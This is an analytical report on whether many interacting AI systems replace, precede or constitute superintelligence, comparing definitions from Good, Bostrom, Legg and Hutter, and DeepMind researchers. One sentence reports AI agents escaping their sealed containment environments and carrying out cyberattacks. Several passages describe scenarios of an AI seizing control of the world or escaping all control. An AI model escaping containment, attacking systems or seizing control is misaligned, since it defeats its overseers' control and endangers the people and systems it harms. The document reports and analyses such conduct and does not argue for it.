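# Whether a world of many AI systems is an alternative to superintelligence or a precursor to it

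## The question and the terms it turns on

Superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, is intelligence far above the human level in nearly all domains. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that most discussion of it has, at least until recently, assumed a single machine that ends up in control of the world. Other writers expect a world of many AI systems that trade, compete and cooperate, but they disagree about how such a world relates to superintelligence. Some think the many systems would take its place, some think they would lead up to it, and others think they would together be a superintelligence.

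People can easily argue about this without noticing which of these claims is at issue. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) argued that AI able to replace human labour would make capital, including factories and data centres, matter more relative to people, and would entrench those who already hold power. Such arguments usually assume a world with many independent agents. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that if one machine controlled everything, people would own things only for as long as the machine allowed it.

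In a forum exchange on the same theme, one commenter doubted that a single superintelligence would arise and seize the world, and saw reason to expect "a more multi-polar community of AIs". Another replied that this could certainly happen before superintelligence, and asked why anyone would frame it as an alternative. The first answered that it was not an alternative, but that a community of AIs below superintelligence made a world with several superintelligences more likely. Their disagreement was therefore about how many superintelligences there would be, not whether any would arise. The second commenter thought that two could arise close enough together only by an odd coincidence, and fairly objected that the first had given no reason why an earlier community of weaker AIs should change that.

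### Capability, numbers and power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". People dispute what exactly must exceed what, and the answer matters a good deal later in this report. But the definition sets no condition on how many such intellects there are or who controls whom.

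Many of the largest AI organisations have human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report by researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities. The report does not rule out that progress will keep accelerating. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) already operate in large numbers. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* reports that over a million registered within days on Moltbook, a social network where humans may only watch. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the sealed environments meant to contain them and carried out cyberattacks.

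A world is multipolar when several agents hold power and none controls the rest, and unipolar when one agent has control. *Superintelligence 17*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, defines a multipolar scenario only as one in which no single agent takes over the world, so the term covers both a world with two superintelligences and a world with none. Writers often use the terms more loosely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats "multipolar" as another word for decentralised, and its "unipolar" scenarios include both a government nationalising the AI laboratories and an AGI escaping everyone's control. Power ends up in one place in both scenarios, but the intelligence of whatever holds it could be very different.

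Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader than its usual use in writing about AI. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine would be a singleton if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could also be one, even without any AI. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

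For Bostrom, these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as how to stop an arms race that every party would rather avoid. He also proposed the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and thought it more likely true than not. He based this partly on the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. The hypothesis is a forecast about political organisation, so it could come true without superintelligence or prove false even if a dozen superintelligences are built.

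Capability and the number of power centres therefore vary independently, and all four combinations are possible.

| | One agency in control | Several powers, none in control |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | A world government run by humans, democratic or dictatorial | Today's states, or an economy of competing human-level AIs |
| Superintelligence | A superintelligent machine that no rival can threaten | A few superintelligent systems in a rough balance of power |

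Talk of "superintelligence or many AIs" tends to obscure the upper right cell. A commenter in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 17* remarked that multipolar scenarios can arise well before anyone can build a superintelligence. The commenter's example was the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of "ems", software copies of human minds made by scanning brains. Ems would be about as intelligent as people, and enormous numbers of them could be competing with each other. A world can also move from one cell to another. The commenter added that AI research would continue in a world of ems, so that world might not stay multipolar for long.

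Many comparisons change both the number of systems and whether they are superintelligent. *two ai futures to choose from* describes two visions of a safe future, one with a single ultra-powerful AI built by trustworthy people and the other with many AI models that almost everyone can use. Safety depends on flawless design in the first vision and on the resilience of a decentralised world, where capabilities check one another, in the second. These opening descriptions specify the number of systems in both visions but specify superintelligence only in the first. If the models in the second are also superintelligent, the choice is between the two lower cells of the table and is only about how power is distributed. If they are not, the choice is also about whether to have superintelligence at all, which an argument for spreading power does not settle.

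The number of AI systems is separate from the number of power centres. Bostrom wrote that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain a great variety of agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, so that its inhabitants hardly ever noticed it. He also allowed for a singleton with no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same fundamental values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. A self-enforcing moral code that spread everywhere could have the same effect, provided it was prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of society. Such worlds look multipolar if we simply count agents, but they are singletons under Bostrom's broad definition of agency.

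This matters for forecasts in which several AIs reach an agreement. AI 2027 is a narrative forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* summarises it as having two possible endings: the leading American company's AI takes over the world, or it forms a coalition with its Chinese rival and the two split the world. The essay classes both endings as control by one AI. Whether the second belongs there depends on how far the coalition acts as a single agent, which we can't learn by counting the systems that formed it.

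### Alternative, precursor or form

A world of many AI systems may be an alternative to superintelligence, a precursor to it, or the form it takes.

A participant in another forum discussion described a fairly pure alternative to superintelligence, claiming that people could get very ambitious benefits from technology, including AI, without the autonomy and unified generality that the word "superintelligence" usually suggests. They then wondered whether a highly distributed, human-centred arrangement might itself count as some form of superintelligence. This changes the claim from a prediction that superintelligence need not arise to a proposal about what to call the arrangement that does, even though the arrangement itself is the same.

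Some precursor claims are only about order, with the many systems coming before superintelligence. The reading-group comment about ems, for example, puts a crowd of human-level minds first but leaves open whether they make superintelligence more likely. The commenter who began the dispute meant something stronger, that the earlier community would affect what came after it. Unlike a claim about order alone, this one needs a mechanism.

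A form claim is the claim that a world of many AI systems is itself a superintelligence. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in a passage about Moltbook that *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AI governance* quotes, wrote that the emerging superintelligence "isn't a machine". The agents there were debating philosophy, swapping technical capabilities and drafting a constitution for themselves, and he saw in this emergent properties that very few people had predicted. Bostrom's book calls the general idea collective superintelligence, meaning a system of many lesser intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system. Moltbook's million registrations measure its size, but showing that it was becoming a collective superintelligence would require evidence of what its agents can do together that people cannot.

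A population of AI systems can be both a precursor to superintelligence and the form it takes. *From AGI to ASI* discusses four pathways from human-level AGI to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, new paradigms in AI, recursive improvement (AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems), and the emergence of superintelligence from large collectives of agents. In the last pathway, a population of AGIs exists first and becomes the superintelligence once it is large or well organised enough. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a similar pattern for AGI itself. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them an AGI, whose general intelligence is mainly collective. If so, the many systems would be the form AGI takes and perhaps a precursor to superintelligence, and the question of whether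 they are an alternative to "advanced AI" would have no clear answer.

The word "alternative" also has more than one sense. In the logical sense, two things are alternatives when they cannot both be true of the same world at the same time. Whether many AI systems and superintelligence exclude each other in this way depends entirely on the definitions. They don't under Bostrom's definition, because a world could contain five intellects that each greatly exceed humans, and all five would be superintelligences. They do if only an agent in charge of the world can count as a superintelligence. Less interestingly, they also do if the many systems are stipulated to fall short of superintelligence both individually and together, but that stipulation describes one moment and gives no reason to expect the shortfall to last.

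Causal exclusion means that one thing prevents the other from happening, which no definition can establish. The commenter who expected a community of AIs also hoped that, with skill and luck, there would be a world government with controlled AGI, strong enough to suppress any self-improving competitor and so delay superintelligence. This is a real causal mechanism, but it works through a world government, which is in the left-hand column of the table, and depends little on there being many AIs. The other commenter accepted that good joint governance by humans and AIs could stop anyone from building a "super-agent", but still expected a benign superintelligence in the end.

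*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* expects that in a world of many comparable AIs, a developer a few months ahead could not gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. If that is right, such a world would prevent a singleton but not superintelligence, since all the leading systems might become superintelligent at about the same pace. An early superintelligence could also prevent a world of many powerful systems from forming, because, as Bostrom noted, an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up.

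Preventing superintelligence also would not guarantee that humans stay in charge. One of the forum commenters thought that, in principle, a runaway process of many AIs could spread and multiply without ever converging on a superintelligence, and level off only after people had lost their power.

### Five cases

Claims about "many AI systems" are easier to test against particular worlds. These five differ in how capable each system is, how capable the systems are together, and how many parties hold power.

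- The lone system: one AI outperforms every person and every human organisation at nearly all cognitive work. No other system comes close to it.
- The copies: one operator runs a million copies of a model about as capable as a typical person and decides what they work on. *AGIs as collectives* gives a reason to expect something like this, which is that anyone who trains an AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times and to let the copies share what they learn.
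- The market: a great many specialised AI services buy from and sell to one another, and although none is superhuman alone, their joint performance is superhuman across nearly all domains. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes the mechanism for weaker agents, with prices combining what each participant knows into capacities that no single participant has.
- The rivals: several AI systems, each superhuman across nearly all domains, pursue different goals. None of them is strong enough to subdue the others.
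- The crowd: large numbers of human-level AI systems compete under many different owners. Even their combined performance does not exceed what large human organisations can already do.

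## Definitions of superintelligence

A definition of superintelligence has to specify four things, though few definitions specify all of them explicitly. These are what kind of thing can count as superintelligent (a single model, a group of systems or a whole economy), which humans it is compared with, how broad a range of tasks the comparison covers, and by how much it must outperform those humans. Two people can agree on every fact about a future world and still disagree about whether it contains a superintelligence, because they differ on one of these four points.

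### The best individual as the standard

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave an early definition, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass" even the cleverest person in every kind of intellectual work. The definition compares the machine with any single person and does not quantify "far". Because it covers all intellectual work, including designing machines, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

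This argument is less secure because it compares the machine with individual people. Large teams design advanced machines, and a machine could far surpass every individual engineer without outperforming the organisation of thousands that built it. It would then speed up work on its successor but might not take that work over. Whether this gap matters in practice depends on how far the machine surpasses individual engineers and how many copies of it its owners can run.

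Bostrom also compared superintelligence with individuals, but his wording changed. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition allows for a digital computer, networked computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, although they can do things no individual can. Applying it to a network of AI systems therefore requires deciding whether the network is one intellect or is more like a company.

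The definition given earlier, from Bostrom's 2014 book, compares superintelligence with "humans". In a lecture critical of the book, Wilks (2019) quotes another passage from it, where the standard is "the best current human minds", and reports that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. A system could meet the first standard but not the second if it did far better than typical people at nearly everything but was no better than a good physicist at physics or a good novelist at fiction.

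In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. Like Good, they compare the system with any human and require a large margin. Their definition is still about ability, but it comes closer than Good's to describing an agent with goals, because steering requires an outcome to steer towards.

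Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, tried to make terms like these measurable with their "Levels of AGI" scale. They rate a system by its performance and by its generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems perform at least as well as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison is only with adults fluent in English. At the top level, a system "outperforms 100% of humans". AlphaFold reaches that level in one narrow task, because it predicts the structure of proteins better than the world's leading scientists. They define an artificial superintelligence as a system that reaches the top level across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

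Unlike Good, Morris and colleagues specify no margin at the top level, so a system slightly better than the best human at every task would qualify. Percentiles rank individuals, so "100% of humans" most naturally means each human separately, not all of them working together. *From AGI to ASI* also reads it this way.

The breadth condition is looser than the exact percentiles suggest. A system's rating is its minimum performance over "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't settle which tasks count, and they hesitate to say what share of them a system must pass. They expect a very high share but probably not all, since people count as generally intelligent even though each person's abilities are uneven. They also leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. If they may, the standard rises as AI improves. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which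 builds on the levels, says the field still lacks empirical grounding.

Morris and colleagues also rate autonomy on a separate scale. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers can choose to give a system less, in principle even a superintelligence. Their definition of superintelligence therefore doesn't require a system to have power, and a superintelligence that only answers questions when asked would meet it.

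### Faster, better, and by how much

One mind can exceed another by a "large" margin in different ways. Bostrom's book distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the reading group on the book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it need not be faster or better at the tasks humans can do.

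A mathematician's mind run at a thousand times its normal speed would get through a year of thought in under nine hours, but it could prove only what the same mathematician could have proved with enough time. The quality form is more like the difference between humans and other animals. Extra time does not close that gap, so a chimpanzee would not learn algebra even if it had a thousand years.

*Superintelligence 5* adds that each form could eventually lead to the others. Fast minds, for example, could presumably work out how to build better ones. The forms therefore differ in what they can do directly, but perhaps not in what they can eventually achieve. They also differ in how easy they are to measure. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, but it is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean.

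*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could achieve all of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. This follows only if AGI means a fully general intelligence that has all human abilities and others besides. If AGI means a system about as capable as a typical person, it is different from superintelligence.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a numerical test for superhuman performance. Testers would sort tasks into families and compare the system's average quality in each family with that of a group of human experts. The system would count as superhuman in a family if the difference, divided by its standard error, reached a threshold such as 2. Superintelligence, at the top of the scale, requires superhuman performance in every family, along with other conditions such as sustained self-improvement.

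But this ratio mainly measures how sure the testers can be that the system is better, rather than how much better it is. Suppose the system averages one point more than the experts, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of ten points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 10/√100 = 1, so the ratio is 1 and the system fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.5, so the ratio rises to 2 and the system passes, although it is no better than before. A definition that requires a system to "far surpass" people has to specify the size of the gap separately.

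On some tasks, no system could greatly outperform humans. Many adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example. This is one good reason for definitions of superintelligence to say "virtually all" tasks rather than "all".

### Organisations and humanity as the standard

Some definitions compare AI with groups of people, because groups can do much that no individual can. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of intelligent systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines superintelligence as an AI system that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms collective human expertise. The essay suggests imagining, as a bare baseline, a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. Since the definition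 describes a single AI system, either these AGIs together count as one system or the essay has shifted to attributing superintelligence to a group.

*From AGI to ASI* gives the most detailed threshold. It uses "ASI" for a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. At a minimum, the system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artefacts (such as textbooks) of 2010. It must also do the same work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

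Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 200,000 person-years. The system would have to produce something better within about a year, for virtually any problem. The researchers compare groups of this size to entire specialised research fields or large corporations. Nobody could run such a comparison across many tasks, so people would have to rely on judgement to decide whether a system had passed.

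This definition uses collectives of experts as its standard to avoid having to distinguish precisely between an individual and a collective. Under this definition, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances that interact with the world in parallel. If the standard were one human expert, a million coordinated human-level AIs might meet it just because there are so many of them, much as a pharmaceutical company can develop a drug that no lone chemist could. Comparing groups with groups removes most, but not all, of this problem, because a million instances still outnumber tens of thousands of experts.

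In this definition, a collective's performance is the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. Ten thousand people would probably write a worse novel together than the best writer among them would alone, so the standard for novels is that writer's work rather than the group's joint effort.

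The standard includes a date because better technology and education make people more capable, so an undated standard would keep changing. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task. The researchers judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. Bostrom's phrase "current human minds" is clearer about which people it means than about which tools they have.

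The drawback of fixing the date is that a future system could pass the threshold by a wide margin while companies with their own AI tools were still keeping up with it. It would be a superintelligence by this definition, but we could infer little from that about whether people could still compete.

The researchers considered an alternative that would handle this better. Under the "human obsolescence" definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans, whatever tools they have. The researchers decided against it partly because it sets a higher bar, potentially quite a bit higher if people can use AI to amplify their abilities far beyond the point where systems pass the chosen threshold.

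They also thought it invited a common oversight. Even if humans could no longer contribute any cognitive work, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that humans find useful and worthwhile, so they would be far from obsolete. That seems to be more a problem with the name than with the test. The objection that the test sets a higher bar is stronger, though it matters only to people who want the word "superintelligence" to apply early.

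*From AGI to ASI* also describes an intermediate case, a system that matches experts across a broad set of tasks but surpasses them in none. This would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, because no person is an expert in everything, so the system would have a wider range of expertise than any individual.

### A score without a human standard

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence without any comparison class. An IQ score only places a person relative to other people, which they thought would work badly for machines whose performance might differ by many orders of magnitude. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

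$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a job. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the rewards define the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
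- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

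The set $E$ is infinite, so Legg and Hutter could not weight every environment equally. They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. With these weights, agents do better on average if they prefer simpler hypotheses.

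As a toy case, suppose there are only three environments. In the alternation game, a player earns reward for making a different move from its last one. In the slide game, resting at the bottom of a playground slide earns a small reward every turn, while climbing earns nothing at first but leads to a larger reward on the way down. The third game is chess. Let their complexities be 2, 3 and 5 bits, which are unrealistically low but keep the arithmetic easy. Perfect play earns a total reward of 1 in each game, and the player can tell from its first observation which game it is playing.

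| | Alternation | Slide | Chess | $\Upsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Alternation specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Slide specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| General learner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.328 |
| Committee of the three specialists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.406 |

The general learner scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.328, which is over ten times the chess specialist's score, even though it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learning program because Deep Blue can only play chess.

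The committee consists of the three specialists and a coordinator that reads the first observation and passes the game to the right specialist. It scores higher than the general learner, though none of its specialists does. A single program that made the same moves as the committee in every situation would also score 0.406, because $\pi$ records only which actions follow which histories, not whether one mind or many produced them. Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's inner workings, and say that it could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

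Someone still has to decide what counts as part of the agent. The committee has a score because its members' moves go through one channel. Several rival AI systems in the same world would each have a score, but they would have no joint score unless someone first chose to treat them as one agent.

The measure has other limitations as a definition of superintelligence. The agent and the environment take turns, so the formula does not record how long the agent thinks before a move. It therefore has no direct counterpart to the tenfold increase in speed that *From AGI to ASI* requires. The scale has a theoretical maximum, reached by an ideal agent called AIXI that no computer could run, but no threshold for superintelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know how high a human would score. They thought humans might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised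 for processing information from the human senses.

The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. *From AGI to ASI* uses the measure conceptually rather than literally, to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum where AGI and superintelligence can be far apart even if nobody draws the exact boundaries.

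The choice of weights is more controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In the toy case, the alternation specialist scores eight times as much as the chess specialist only because its game is simpler. With equal weights they would tie, and if the weights favoured complex tasks, the chess specialist would score higher.

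### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) object to placing intelligence above or below a "human scale". They argue that intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relations between minds, so it is not a single quantity that must be clearly less or greater than ours. They also find it unclear what the human scale would be, because human intelligence is already collective. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what those accounts did for the wider economy. In their view, the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

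*From AGI to ASI* partly accepts this, granting that a system's abilities may be "jagged", far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others. But its approach suggests that averaging over a sufficiently broad range of tasks is enough to compare systems, whatever dimensions their intelligence has.

In the toy case, the committee does better than the general learner in all three games, so it ranks higher under any weights. The two specialists, in alternation and chess, are each better at something, so their order depends on the weights. A broad average is therefore enough when one system is better at virtually everything, which is what *From AGI to ASI* requires of a superintelligence. It is much less convincing for systems with mixed abilities, where it can also hide a serious weakness behind many strengths. Systems may well have mixed abilities for a long time before any of them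 is superhuman at virtually everything, and the objection is serious during that period.

Averaging does not address the point that human intelligence is collective. *From AGI to ASI* addresses it by describing its human comparison group in detail, including the group's size, time and technology, so the standard already includes much of what institutions and shared knowledge add to individual minds. A definition can measure against a particular group of humans, as long as it specifies which, even though Evans and colleagues are right that there is no single human scale.

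*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes replacing human standards entirely with a measure of how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including tasks outside the human domain. It describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities and argues that the most capable AI systems need not have the same ones. This measure may be a better guide for engineers, but it is less useful for judging whether people could still compete with AI systems or control them, because that requires some comparison with people.

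The definitions answer the four questions as follows.

| Definition | Bearer | Comparison class | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far better |
| Bostrom, 1998 | An intellect, possibly networked computers, but not a company | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Bostrom, 2014, general | An intellect | "Humans" or "the best current human minds" | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better |
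| Bostrom, 2014, speed form | An intellect | A human mind | What a human can do | Much faster |
| Bostrom, 2014, quality form | An intellect | Humans | Tasks beyond humans in practice | A difference in kind |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A mind | Any human | Almost all prediction and steering | Much more capable |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | An AI system | Every individual human | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Any margin |
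| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | An agent | Groups of experts | Every family of tasks tested | Statistically significant |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Intelligent systems | Humanity as a whole | Capabilities in general | Far better |
| *Keep the Future Human* | An AI system | Collective human expertise | All domains | Far better |
| *From AGI to ASI* | A system, possibly of millions of instances | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better and about ten times faster |
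| Legg and Hutter | Anything that turns observations and rewards into actions | None | All computable environments with bounded reward, with more weight on simple ones | None, only a continuous score |

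## Superintelligence made up of many lesser systems

Several of these definitions allow a superintelligence to have many members, but Bostrom's collective form requires it. Together, the members must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5* notes that such a system can improve by adding members or organising them better, and that it does best on tasks that can be split into parts for different members to do at the same time.

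Bostrom used "current" to mean the early twenty-first century. He accepted that human civilisation today might be approaching superintelligence relative to the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands. But no company, government or scientific field that existed in 2014 can qualify, because each is part of the baseline that a superintelligence must vastly outperform. As an example of what might qualify, he imagined a planet called MegaEarth. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, which implies a population of seven quadrillion, about a million times the Earth's.

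A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubted that numbers would help so much, because the world has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century but not a thousand Mozarts. The commenter also claimed, from unpublished counts of major discoveries, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation, since a field can absorb only a limited number of papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If organisation is the bottleneck, a well-coordinated population of AIs could achieve far more than its size suggests, but good coordination would help much less if discoveries are getting harder.

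One reader of Bostrom's book complained that its definition of collective superintelligence uses a different standard from its general definition of superintelligence. A single intellect has to greatly exceed humans, whereas a group has to greatly exceed what groups can already do. The reader found it odd for the threshold to depend on the kind of entity, because if something important happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should expect something similar when an organisation reaches that level. Another reader replied that Bostrom was mainly interested in something other than humanity that could outperform all of humanity and become invincible. Walmart and South Korea are more capable than any living person, but neither is about to outperform all of humanity or become invincible.

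The reply explains why Bostrom chose a higher threshold for groups, but the explanation depends on power, which his definitions leave out. I think the complaint is correct about the definitions. Applying the general standard to corporations shows how much the difference matters.

### The corporation test

Corporations easily outperform any individual on some tasks. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, whose best passenger aircraft is probably far better than anything a single Boeing engineer could design. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, adds that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. All of this work can be divided into pieces that one person can handle.

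Corporations do much worse on work that can't be divided among many people. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could find its strongest player and let that person choose the moves, but it probably could not play far above that player's level, so it would lose to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess against a large online crowd that voted on its moves, and he won. Arbital suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

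Experiments with small groups show a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys several, mostly from the first half of the twentieth century. In one from 1932, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, and members tended to reject each other's wrong suggestions. In another, from 1938, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 experiment with puzzles like "twenty questions", groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These are small studies of simple tasks, so they are better evidence of why groups help than of how capable a large organisation can be.

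Corporations also lack speed superintelligence. AISafety.info points out that no number of people could program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. A company can finish a lot of work in a year, but it cannot think about any one thing faster than its employees can, and it often reacts more slowly than they do. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retailer. An employee can step in at once, but any contribution from the company's collective intelligence must have come months or years earlier, when people designed the procedures.

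It is less clear that a group of lesser minds can't match the quality of a better mind's thinking. AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. This seems plausible, but it is a thought experiment, and a corporation could hire someone as able as Einstein. A more defensible claim is that a group does about as well as its best member on a task like this. A commenter on the article thought that clever enough organisation might let human-level minds emulate a deeper one, but admitted it was unclear how far this could go.

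Some writers apply a stricter test for superintelligence. One of them, commenting on the AI Impacts article, argued that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not "instrumentally efficient". An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can never find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses. Modern chess programs are close to this relative to human players. Corporations are nowhere near it. For example, a company's share price often rises when it corrects a mistake that outsiders had noticed for years. Someone pointed out in reply that efficiency is relative, so an institution could be efficient compared with one person but not with a market. None of the definitions in the previous section requires instrumental efficiency. A system could greatly outperform humans at nearly everything and still occasionally make a mistake that they would recognise.

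Corporations are superhuman at work that can be divided up but roughly human at the rest, so they fall well short of Bostrom's general standard, which covers "virtually all domains". But some of their limits come from having human members rather than from being groups. People think at a fixed speed, talk slowly, cannot be copied and often care more about their own careers than about the company. Groups of AI systems need not share any of these limits.

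### DeepMind's multi-agent pathway

*From AGI to ASI* argues that AGIs could form superintelligent groups, much as people form research institutions that solve problems no single polymath could.

A hierarchy, such as a fully automated corporation, would divide problems into parts and assign each part to a member with suitable skills. This could let the group work around the limits of any one member, such as its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or its specialised training. The researchers think such a company might have goals that differ from its members' goals.

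In a market, no one has to design the division of labour. Auctions and prices would coordinate large numbers of AGIs, each responding to local incentives. The researchers think this system could solve problems of discovery and resource allocation at unprecedented speed, in ways no participant understood. This is the market case described earlier in the report, with more capable members.

Copies of a single AGI could coordinate more centrally than people do. They could share goals, exchange information at very high bandwidth and pool the raw signals they learn from. Human organisations often need many layers of management because a chief executive cannot talk to 50,000 people. An AGI chief executive more or less could, so an organisation of copies might need fewer layers.

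The researchers don't predict that any one of these forms will win. They also acknowledge that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, with one general model playing different roles when given different instructions. The benefits of today's groups therefore often come from working in parallel. The researchers consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical language models can gain much from working together.

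Elsewhere, the researchers consider millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than at first. They write that "it seems hard to argue" that this would not be the step from AGI to superintelligence, even though each system might still be at human level.

If each of the million copies described earlier worked 100 times as fast as a human, together they would do 100 million person-years of work in one year. That is 500 times the 200,000 person-years that the experts in the threshold would do in ten years.

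The difficulty is therefore the copies' ability rather than their number, since the threshold describes experts and an AGI in this sense is about as capable as a median person. Each copy would have a century of thinking time per calendar year, but it could use that time to become an expert only if it could keep learning from experience, which is still hard for AI systems. Some tasks may also need an insight that no amount of ordinary thought would produce. The claim is very plausible for large projects that are easy to divide into parts, but less so for "virtually all tasks", which the definition requires.

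### When numbers help

How much a group gains from extra members depends on the task. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the work divides perfectly among $N$ workers, while the rest has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the speed-up as

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

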